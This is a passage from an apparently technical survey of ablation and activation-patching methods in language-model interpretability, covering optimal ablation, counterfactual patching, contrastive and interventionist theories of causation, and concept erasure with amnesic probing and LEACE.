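Paul and Hall's distinction between default and deviant states supports using zero for such a feature. A system stays in its default state unless something acts on it, so imagining a cause absent means imagining the system in that state. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock add a ranking of normality to causal models and judge causes using alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. By either standard, zeroing an active feature is a good way to make it absent.

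The argument assumes that what is normal for text in general is also normal for the task. A feature that responds to personal names is rarely active in ordinary text but may be active at every name in an IOI prompt. On that task, zero is abnormal and the mean is close to the feature's usual strength.

Each feature's default is also defined separately from those of other features. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for singular nouns and another for plural nouns. Both are off on most tokens, but one of them is on at every noun. Zeroing the singular feature at a singular noun leaves both features off, which is the default for each, but the model then has a noun that is neither singular nor plural, a combination that never occurs in normal operation.

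*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) extends the idea of a default to ordinary neurons. It supposes that a neuron stays at a baseline, typically zero, when the input contains nothing it responds to, and moves away from that baseline in proportion to the features it detects. The neurons examined are the individual numbers that an attention head computes just before its output. Most had values clustered symmetrically around zero, but a minority did not. One had two peaks, neither at zero, and the mean of such a neuron may fall in the gap between them.

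Their remedy, peak ablation, sets each disabled neuron to its most common value. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest one. To test this, they disabled randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, 10% at a time. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly. With half of the attention neurons disabled, it predicted 51.3% correctly with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. This order fits the hypothesis, but the differences are small. In an image model, the three methods were indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, peak values did worse than zeros once 90% of the neurons were disabled.

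Resampling did much more damage in Mistral, leaving 18% to 27% of predictions correct. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so this result is weak evidence about resampling from the prompts of a single task.

### Total ablation, deletion and spoofing

Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet a condition that Li and Janson use to define complete removal. Write M(x) for the model's output on x, and M(x, a) for its output on x when the component has the value a. A method is a total ablation if it produces

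M(X, A), where A is statistically independent of X.

Here X is a randomly chosen input and A is the replacement, which may be constant or random. Independence means knowing the replacement does not help to guess the input.

Counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a matched prompt, fails this condition because the match depends on the current prompt. In the toy model of verb agreement, the matched prompt's value is 4 whenever the subject is singular and 6 whenever it is plural, so it identifies the subject as reliably as the original value did. The later parts of the model just treat singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. Adding random noise to an activation isn't a total ablation either, because the result still includes the original value.

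Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information about x that later parts of the model would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of information that is false or inconsistent. The new value may lead the model to treat x as some other input, or it may contradict the information about x in the remaining components, making later activations incoherent in a way that did not occur in training.

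They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. They measure the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. If p is the intact model's distribution over answers and q is the ablated model's, then

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

with the sum running over the possible answers. The intact classifier gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappears and the model responds rationally, it gives each label one half, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it has on the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Deletion explains the 0.69, and anything above that is the work of spoofing.

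A normal activation can cause spoofing, as in this example, where the component has a value that it takes on an ordinary input but that is wrong for the current one. An activation outside the usual range causes no spoofing if later parts treat it exactly as they would have treated the original. Li and Janson therefore consider their distinction more precise than a ban on all off-distribution states. They add that such a ban would rule out nearly every ablation, because a component's value can usually be worked out from the values around it, and changing it alone breaks that relation.

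### The constant that does the least harm

Every total ablation removes all the information a component carries about the input. Li and Janson reason that if two total ablations do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from spoofing. The best estimate of the damage from deletion itself is therefore the smallest damage that any total ablation can do. They frame this as asking how well the model could have performed on a task without the component.

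For a constant c, let

g(c) = the average over X of L(M(X, c), M(X))

where L measures how far the ablated output is from the original one. They use the KL divergence, so g(c) is zero if the replacement changes nothing. Optimal ablation writes in the constant a* for which g is smallest, and the resulting average damage, g(a*), is the optimal loss gap.

The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Any total ablation uses a replacement A that is independent of X, so the inputs on which A equals some value c are a fair sample of all inputs, and the average damage on them is g(c). The method's overall damage is therefore an average of g(c) over the values that A takes. Every g(c) is at least g(a*), so the average is also at least g(a*).

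The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. A method that could use a different value for each input might return the original activation and do no damage. The proof therefore doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the input.

In the toy model, where "is" and "are" are the only possible answers, these definitions give a loss gap of 6.9 for zeroing, averaged over singular and plural prompts. Resampling gives 1.0, since half the time it draws a value from a prompt with the same grammatical number and changes nothing. The mean value of 5 gives 0.24, and no constant does better, because moving away from 5 raises the gap on one kind of prompt more than it lowers it on the other. Every constant had the same average effect on the score in the first section, but their KL divergences differ because KL divergence increases far more for a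 confident wrong answer than it decreases for extra confidence in a right one.

The optimal constant equals the mean here only because the toy model is symmetrical. No formula gives a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For the comparison on IOI, they fit a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and a single constant for all later positions.

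### The comparison on indirect object identification

For this comparison, Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time. They used counterfactual ablation as a reference, replacing all the names in the prompt with random new ones.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
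| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, the optimal gap is 11.1% of the gap from zeroing. If the excess is spoofing, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing such a component comes from the zero itself rather than from the missing information. On the same assumption, the replacement value causes about two thirds of the damage with mean replacement and more than four fifths with resampling.

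The rank correlation measures how closely two methods agree on which components matter most, with 1 for identical orderings. Optimal ablation agrees most with counterfactual ablation, and zeroing agrees least. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because counterfactual ablation with a well-matched prompt avoids most contradictions with the rest of the sentence. But they also argue that counterfactual ablation still suffers from spoofing, because it removes no more information than optimal ablation and does more damage. Counterfactual ablation is therefore an imperfect reference, and a correlation of 0.907 with it shows that two methods agree, though they could share an error.

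The median ratio of the optimal gap to the counterfactual gap is 88.9%, so the choice between optimal and counterfactual ablation makes little difference for a typical component. But the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must have counterfactual gaps far larger than their optimal ones. Counterfactual ablation also ranks these components as the most important, so the choice of method matters most for the components that researchers are most likely to write about.

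Li and Janson also searched for circuits, ablating everything outside them. They counted 32,491 connections between the model's components. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

Li and Janson then looked at circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. When measured with the other ablation methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had loss gaps 84 to 85% lower than the hand-made IOI circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. Li and Janson find the 29% figure more believable, because a careful study of the mechanism had presumably found most of the important parts.

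### Is optimal ablation the canonical choice?

Li and Janson call their method canonical "in a certain sense", meaning that it alone answers their question about the best performance possible without the component. They prove this, but it is less clear whether other researchers should ask the same question.

A component that writes the same vector on every prompt in D has a gap of zero under optimal, mean and resample ablation, because all three replace the vector with itself. Suppose that an MLP writes a constant vector on every IOI prompt, signaling to later layers that the next word should be a name. Without this signal, the model might answer "the". Optimal ablation keeps the signal, so the MLP appears unimportant. This is correct if we want to know where the model gets its information about Mary and John, but not if we want to know what it needs to complete the sentence. Of the methods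 here, only zero ablation would reveal that the model depends on the MLP, but the measured effect would also include any other disruption caused by zeroing.

The fitted constant may encode the typical content of a task more specifically. Li and Janson applied their method to causal tracing, which removes the subject of a factual prompt and then restores one part of the network at a time to see which parts bring the answer back. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", their conference slides label the constant that replaces "Paris" as a "generic country". If that is what the constant represents, the model still receives the information that a country is involved, and the experiment tests only how the model determines which one.

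The older version of causal tracing adds random noise to the representation of the subject, which is not a total ablation. On a set of factual prompts, GPT-2-XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the fitted constant to 8.7%, so the constant removed more of the useful information even though it is designed to be the gentler replacement. The constant also gave more sharply localised results. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The 42.6% figure calls for some caution because Li and Janson fitted the constant to maximise the recovery from restoring the layers in question, but this can't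 explain the low recovery in the middle layers.

Fitting also raises a problem for circuits. When most of the network is outside the circuit, there are up to about 19,000 adjustable numbers, and Li and Janson refitted them for every circuit they evaluated. None of these numbers depends on the prompt, so they can't supply the missing name, but they can shift the levels at which the remaining components respond and so adapt the circuit to working alone. Li and Janson had a similar concern when they decided against a separate constant for each connection, partly because it might increase the model's capacity to compute. Refitting could also explain the narrow gap between the hand-made circuits and the optimised ones, because if it makes up for some of what a circuit lacks, it will help the poorer circuits most.

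A rival proposal for testing circuits searches for the worst case instead of the best. Components outside a circuit may have large effects that cancel out when the experimenter disables all of them, so the circuit looks complete when it isn't. An adversary therefore chooses which of the excluded components to disable, looking for the combination that raises the loss most. A circuit that still performs well under this test doesn't depend on the rest of the network, whereas good performance under optimal ablation shows only that some favourable setting of the rest exists. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* argues more generally that the type of ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform, and therefore which circuit is best.

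Li and Janson's experiments date from 2024, and those on IOI and factual recall used models that OpenAI released in 2019. Their comparison has had some influence on informal work, including the LessWrong post on Gemma, which cites it as a precedent. The post's author had found that zeroing a head and replacing it with its mean led to different conclusions about the same feature. The author tried only those two replacements, not a fitted constant, which takes more work to find than an average.

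Li and Janson also propose an extension that fits a small number k of constants instead of one and uses whichever harms performance least on each input. This is no longer total ablation, because the choice of constant depends on the input. It tests whether the component only sorts inputs into k classes. In the toy model, one constant leaves a loss gap of 0.24, while two constants, 6 and 4, leave none, which correctly identifies the component as a detector of singular and plural.

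## Nearest-alternative replacement: patching from a matched input

In total ablation, the replacement value must not depend on the current input. Counterfactual ablation deliberately breaks this rule by giving the component the value it would have had if one thing about the input had been different, so each prompt needs its own replacement.

### Copying a value from one run into another

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which should be completed with "Rome" and "Paris". The experimenter saves an MLP's activation on the Louvre prompt and copies it into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If "Rome" becomes less likely relative to "Paris", the MLP carries information about the landmark that affects the answer.

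The logit difference is m(x) on the original prompt and m(x′) on the matched prompt. Copying a value from the matched run into the original run usually gives a result between these two, so researchers often divide the ablation effect by m(x′) − m(x). A score of 0 means that copying the value changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it produced the full change. In the toy model of verb agreement, the logit differences for the two prompts are 8 points apart, and copying the plural value into the singular run produces 6 points of that change, so the score is 0.75. The other 2 points come from the network's other evidence about the subject.

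Copying a value also tests what a component represents. According to Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, mainstream philosophical theories hold that a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. An experimenter who copies the plural value into a singular run creates a misrepresentation, and can then see whether the model treats the subject as plural. Zeroing the component might also produce "are", but it would be hard to tell whether the model had processed the subject as plural or had stopped working properly.

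### What the two prompts share

Replacing the component's activation a(x) in a run on x with its activation on the matched prompt, a(x′), is the same as adding the difference a(x′) − a(x). Anything the component encodes the same way on both prompts stays in place. Counterfactual ablation is therefore partial, and the matched prompt determines which part it removes.

Heimersheim and Nanda show this by pairing the Colosseum prompt with other sentences. An Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", changes only the language, so patching with it locates components that encode the prompt's language. The Louvre prompt stays in English but names a different landmark. The experimenter can compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find out how the model decides which fact about a landmark to recall.

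If patching a component from a matched prompt has no effect, this shows only that the component doesn't carry the difference between the prompts, or that the output doesn't depend on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Suppose one component prepares the model to name a country. Both prompts call for a country, so the component's activation is much the same on each, and copying it changes nothing. Yet the model might not name a country without that component.

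Mueller and colleagues describe the method as having high precision and low recall, because the components it identifies are relevant to the chosen contrast but it misses others that the task needs. They consider mean ablation to have low precision and high recall. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "The dog", although the neuron has no general role in verb agreement. The two approaches can still rank components similarly. On indirect object identification, Li and Janson's fitted constants gave nearly the same order of importance as patching from matched prompts with different names.

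### Three meanings of "nearest"

The nearest alternative could be the nearest activation, the nearest input, or the nearest input that calls for a different answer.

If "nearest" means the closest activation value, such as 5.9 instead of 6, the effect shrinks to zero as the shift does. But the effect divided by the shift approaches the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves away from its actual value. In the toy model, the gradient is 3. Multiplying it by the shift to the plural value gives 3 × (4 − 6) = −6, which is exactly the effect of copying that value.

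Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation for large models, estimates the effect of patching each component. Testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small by copying activations takes 144 further runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching needs only the two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that provides gradients during training. It still needs a matched prompt to determine how far, and in which direction, each activation would move.

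The estimate fails where the model's response levels off. Suppose later parts of the toy model limit the component's contribution, 3(a − 5), to between −2 and 2. On the singular prompt, a is 6, so the contribution is 3 before the limit and 2 after it. Lowering a to 5.9 reduces the unlimited contribution to 2.7, which is still cut to 2, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution patching gives an estimated effect of zero. But copying in the value of a from the plural prompt changes the contribution from 2 to −2 and the answer from "is" to "are".

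The nearest input isn't a reliable choice either. "The managers" and "The manger" each differ from "The manager" by one letter, but only "The managers" changes the verb from "is" to "are". A component that encodes grammatical number should have the same value for "The manger" as for "The manager", so copying its activation from "The manger" would have no effect. Someone using this patch to test verb agreement would wrongly conclude that the component plays no part in it.

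Requiring the matched prompt to have a different answer solves this problem, because the experimenter first chooses a relevant alternative and then keeps everything else as similar as possible. It also guarantees that there is a relevant difference to find, which there might not be if the answers were the same. If an experimenter copied the entire residual stream after any layer, at every position, from one run into the other, the model would give the first run's answer, so the stream at that layer must contain whatever makes the answers differ.

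### Matched prompts for indirect object identification

A prompt can be changed in several ways that alter the answer, and the choice of change determines what patching traces. Heimersheim and Nanda vary only the names in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the altered prompt | Answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
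| John and Mary … Mary | John | The right name and its position | The names in the first sentence |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The right name | Its position, second in the first sentence |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | All the names | The pattern of repetition |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated | The names in the first sentence |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names and the repetition | The sentence around them |

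Suppose one head encodes "the answer is Mary" and another encodes "the answer is the second name". If the altered prompt is "John and Mary … Mary", both heads change, so the experimenter can't tell them apart. If it is "Mary and John … Mary", only the head that encodes the name changes, because the answer is still the second name.

To single out the head that encodes position, one can swap the first two names in "John and Mary … John" to get "Mary and John … John". The answer is still "Mary", but it now comes first. Copying this head's activation into a run on the original prompt would make later parts of the model use the first name, which is "John" in that prompt, so the model would give the wrong answer even though both prompts call for "Mary". A pair with the same answer can therefore sometimes be useful when the experimenter has a specific idea of what the component might encode. Otherwise,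 requiring a different answer is a good default.

The choice of names also affects results in a real model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda changed the name of the giver, as in the first row of the table, and copied each head's activation from the original run into the altered one. They averaged the effects over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With logit difference as the measure, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but only one of the three main name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every version of the method found all three name movers. Zhang and Nanda suggest that changing the giver traces the right name or its position, while changing the names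 in the first clause shows where the model processes the names themselves.

The altered prompt can make a harmful component undetectable. Two heads in GPT-2 Small consistently make the right name less likely. On the altered prompts, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so copying in a harmful head's activation could reduce it by at most 0.03. That was barely enough to stand out from the other heads, and one of the two went undetected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected. The logit difference detected both, because it has no lower limit, whereas a probability can't fall below zero.

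Zhang and Nanda also compared matched prompts with adding random noise to the vectors that represent the important words. On factual questions, the peak measured importance of GPT-2 XL's middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. One possible reason is that noise disrupts more than the fact in question. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average of 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda changed the giver to the other name, the name movers behaved normally and attended to the new right answer. With noise, the name movers gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the original logit difference, compared with all of it when the altered prompt was an ordinary sentence. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they recommend matched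 prompts wherever possible.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered prompt corrupted, and they can copy activations in either direction between the two runs. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and shows whether the model needs the original activation to keep its answer. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and shows whether the original activation is enough to restore the answer. Zhang and Nanda used denoising throughout and left the comparison with noising to later work.

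In the toy model, patching in either direction changes the score for "is" by 6. Writing the plural value into a singular run lowers the score, and writing the singular value into a plural run raises it. The size is the same because the component's contribution is simply added to that of the rest of the network.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how this symmetry can fail with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C. If C produces the right answer only when both A and B have their clean values, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted. An experimenter who used only denoising would find C and miss both A and B. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one alone has no effect because the other is still clean.

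Noising corresponds to Lewis's test for two events that both happened, while denoising corresponds to the case where neither happened and the question is whether the effect would have occurred if the cause had.

A component that is enough to restore an output in denoising may still depend on earlier components, as another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples shows. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as enough. Restoring the neuron's output is enough by itself because the experimenter saved it from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so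 the result doesn't show that the neuron can recognise the phrase without the head.

More matched prompts would help to separate the parts. Corrupting only "Nobel" in one set and only "Peace" in another shows which component depends on which word. Path patching is another option. It sends the copied activation to only one chosen later component, while the others still receive the original value. This can distinguish a component that affects the output only through a later one from a component that affects it directly while the later one strengthens or weakens its signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

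Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when looking for components, partly because this reduces the tendency of denoising to find too little and of noising to find too much. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter then noises the rest of the model and checks that the behaviour remains.

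### Rather than what?

A patching result involves a cause, an effect and an alternative to each. In the toy model, the value 6 rather than 4 leads to "is" rather than "are". According to contrastive theories of causation, causal claims in general need such alternatives. Weber and De Bal, who consider the approach useful in genetics and physics, quote Jonathan Schaffer's 2005 version: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". Here c and e are the actual cause and effect, and C* and E* are sets of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes versions that add an alternative only to the cause or only to the effect.

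On Schaffer's view, the claim that drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death is incomplete. Drinking hemlock rather than nothing caused him to die rather than live, but drinking hemlock rather than jumping off a cliff did not. These statements don't contradict each other, because they compare drinking hemlock with different alternatives. The toy table's rows that replace 6 with 4 and with 5.9 are consistent for the same reason. The model outputs "is" rather than "are" because the value is 6 rather than 4, but not because it is 6 rather than 5.9.

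This also explains one difficulty with random noise. A logit difference compares two answers, and a corrupted prompt about the Louvre provides the second, "Paris". A prompt with noise added has no well-defined answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the matched prompt to calculate the difference.

The alternatives in C* may not all have the same effect. Northcott (2008) argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all of the alternatives in C* are suitably related to those in E* or none are. If C* contains both 4 and 5.9, the claim about "is" isn't uniform, because 4 changes the answer and 5.9 doesn't. An average over randomly chosen replacements can hide this mixture. On the singular prompt, resampling leaves the score unchanged half the time and lowers it by 6 the other half, so no single replacement has the average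 effect of −3.

McDonnell objects that contrastive theories still have to say which alternative is relevant. Any event can count as a cause when compared with something drastic enough, such as a nuclear holocaust. Contrastivists accept such causal claims as true but consider them irrelevant in most conversations. In McDonnell's view, this only moves the problem from semantics (what a causal claim means) to pragmatics (what is appropriate to say in a given context). He adds that Schaffer himself later found it far from obvious how a single context could supply alternatives for both the cause and the effect.

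The objection is less serious for an experimenter than for someone analysing everyday speech. A researcher can publish the matched prompts, and anyone who disagrees with the choice of alternative can repeat the experiment with another. But a summary of the result can mislead if it leaves out the comparison. "This head matters for indirect object identification" sounds like a general claim, when the experiment may have shown only that the head matters when the giver is John rather than Mary.

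### Interventionism and the variables problem

Interventionism, which James Woodward set out in 2003, defines causes by what would happen if someone changed them. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else stays fixed. The theory uses a causal model instead of a closest possible world. The model lists variables, the values each can take, and how each depends on the others.

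Neural networks are unusually well suited to intervention, since researchers know every calculation and can overwrite any value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes a broadly interventionist approach and treats activation patching as one kind of intervention. Patching sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input, so it can only use values that actual inputs produce.

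Without such a restriction, almost any component would count as a cause, because setting it to an extreme enough value would probably disturb the output. But a list of allowed values can also be too short. In an example from McDonnell, the variable is what Socrates drinks. If the values include wine or nothing at all, the hemlock was a cause of his death, because an alternative would have saved him. If the only values are hemlock and arsenic, he dies either way, so the hemlock was not a cause within that model.

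McDonnell connects this with what Laura Franklin-Hall calls the variables problem. We have to choose a model's variables and values before we can use it to determine what causes what, and interventionism doesn't settle that choice. He concludes that interventionists, like contrastivists, have moved the question of which alternatives are relevant without answering it, since it now has to be settled when building the model.

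The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of values. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. When all four inputs are 0, B₁, B₂ and the output are all 1. Setting B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1 changes the output to 0, so B₁ is a cause of the output.

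Geiger and colleagues then give an equivalent description that replaces B₁ and B₂ with D₁ and D₂. D₁ is the same as B₁, recording whether the first two inputs match. D₂ is computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Setting D₁ to 0 while keeping D₂ at 1 leaves the output unchanged, so D₁ is not a cause of the output. The two descriptions disagree about whether the same variable is a cause because the first keeps B₂ fixed during the intervention and the second keeps D₂ fixed. They use the circuit to show that one system can have several sets of variables, but it also illustrates Franklin-Hall's problem.

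Patching a whole attention head partly avoids this difficulty, since the network's design already makes the head a separate unit. The difficulty returns with directions in activation space, because the experimenter has to choose them. What stays fixed when one direction changes depends on which other directions are used to describe the rest of the activation.

### Behaviours without a natural pair

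The choice of prompts also limits what a patching experiment can discover. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request does so because the request is toxic or because of something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as a mention of a particular demographic group. Suppose the experimenter pairs a toxic request that mentions such a group with a harmless one that doesn't. Patching may locate components that control refusal, but it can't show which of the two differences they respond to. A better pair would differ only in toxicity or only in the mention of the group, but to construct it, the experimenter must already suspect that the group matters.

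Mueller and colleagues think that matched prompts work best for a contrast between two options, and are arguably only principled there. English verb agreement is a good fit because a subject is either singular or plural. Each month, however, has eleven alternatives, and each alternative can reveal something different. A component that only distinguishes summer from winter might have no effect when "June" is paired with "July" but a large one when it is paired with "December". Mueller and colleagues mention an earlier study of gender bias that had to go through all the relevant pronouns and personas. The researchers in that study acknowledged that it would be hard to cover every grammatical gender.

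Copying activations position by position also requires two prompts with the same number of tokens. A one-token name is easy to replace with another, but a polite refusal and a rude one are rarely the same length. Zhang and Nanda allow noise as a substitute when no suitable replacement exists.

If a prompt has a right answer but no obvious wrong one, Mueller suggests measuring only the logit of the right answer. The experimenter can then replace the component's activation with its average or with its value on an unrelated prompt. But this loses the precise comparison that matched prompts allow.

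Training data for reward models already come in pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. *reward-lens* uses these as its clean and corrupted inputs. By default, it copies activations from the rejected response into the preferred one, and a score of 1 means that this patch removes the model's preference entirely. Researchers don't have to construct a contrast, but the two responses may differ in length, tone and accuracy together. The experiment can then find components that affect the preference without showing which of these differences they encode.

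Mueller and colleagues describe another approach that uses labelled examples instead of matched ones. In one case, researchers learned which parts of a language model to disable so that it would stop producing toxic text, and then disabled those parts for every prompt. They did not have to write a harmless counterpart for each toxic prompt, but someone still has to decide which texts count as toxic, and Mueller and colleagues warn that such labels are slow to collect and easy to get wrong.

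## Removing one property and leaving the rest

A matched prompt isolates one property, but someone has to write that prompt. Total ablation doesn't require a second prompt, but it discards everything the component encodes about the current prompt. Concept erasure is meant to avoid both problems. The experimenter edits an activation to remove information about one chosen property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and otherwise changes the activation as little as possible. The edit removes the property and uses the nearest alternative for everything else, much as McDonnell would remove an event's essential features and leave the rest alone.

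### Amnesic probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing the information and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. The paper tested this on the language model BERT by editing the vectors from which BERT predicts words.

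Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the property and deletes the directions that the classifier relies on. It repeats both steps on what is left until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much as removing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property. The second gives the network the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrains the final step. If performance doesn't recover, the edit must have removed something else as well.

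Unedited BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input. Removing coarse part-of-speech classes, such as noun and verb, reduced accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, although a probe could detect that information with 85% accuracy. Removing each word's syntactic function reduced accuracy to 7%, but random deletion also reduced it to 12%. The method had deleted 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, leaving little to predict from.

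### The smallest edit that works

An invented example shows why repeated projection removes so much. A component outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first is 1 for a statement and −1 for a question. The second is x₁ + z, where z is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. All four combinations of sentence type and subject number are equally common, and we want to erase z.

The classifier that separates singular from plural by the widest margin uses x₂ − x₁, which equals z. Deleting that direction leaves values that are still higher on average for singular subjects, so a second classifier uses the only direction left. Deleting that one also removes the difference between statements and questions.

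Mean projection is a gentler method that deletes the direction between the two class averages. Here the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it sets x₂ to 0. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) instead sets x₂ to x₁, so it also keeps what x₂ encoded about the type of sentence.

| Original activation | Subject | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | singular | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
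| (1, 0) | plural | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | singular | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | plural | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three edits make singular and plural subjects indistinguishable. LEACE moves each activation halfway towards the activation for the same type of sentence with the other kind of subject. In the toy model of verb agreement, where the component outputs only 6 or 4, LEACE would replace either value with 5, as mean ablation does.

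*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) aims for linear guardedness. An activation linearly guards a property if, for every convex loss (including those minimised by logistic regression and least squares), no linear predictor of the property achieves a lower average loss than the best predictor that ignores the activation. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property.

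With a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average can't increase the expected loss. If all classes have the same average, the predictor gives the same output for every input after this replacement, so it can't beat the best constant prediction. If the averages differ, a linear predictor can reduce its loss by giving some weight to the difference.

For a property with two values, let d be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is

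new x = x − t(x)·d, where t(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Here t(x) is the least-squares linear prediction of the property, centred on zero and scaled so that it rises by 1 from one class average to the other. In the example, d = (0, 2) and t(x) = (x₂ − x₁)/2, so the edit subtracts x₂ − x₁ from x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged.

To see why no linear edit is smaller, note that any edit that makes the class averages equal must send d to zero. It can therefore keep only linear measurements that don't change along d, and t(x) is uncorrelated with all of them. Any other permitted edit differs from LEACE by a combination of these measurements, so the average squared distances add:

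change made by the other edit = change made by LEACE + distance between the two results

In the example, mean projection changes the activation by 2. The change LEACE makes accounts for 1 of this, and the distance between the two results, such as (1, 1) and (1, 0), accounts for the other 1. This distance is never negative, so LEACE makes the smallest change, even if some coordinates are weighted more heavily than others.

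### Repeating the BERT experiment

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives the percentage of words BERT still predicted correctly after each edit and, in brackets, the percentage after deleting the same number of random directions. Without any edit, BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

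| Property removed | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic function (41 classes) | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For the first two properties, repeated projection did less damage than random deletion, so this result is no evidence that BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE pass this control for all three properties. They also do better on the other control. Restoring the correct labels after either method brought accuracy to about 97%, compared with 87% for syntactic function after repeated projection.

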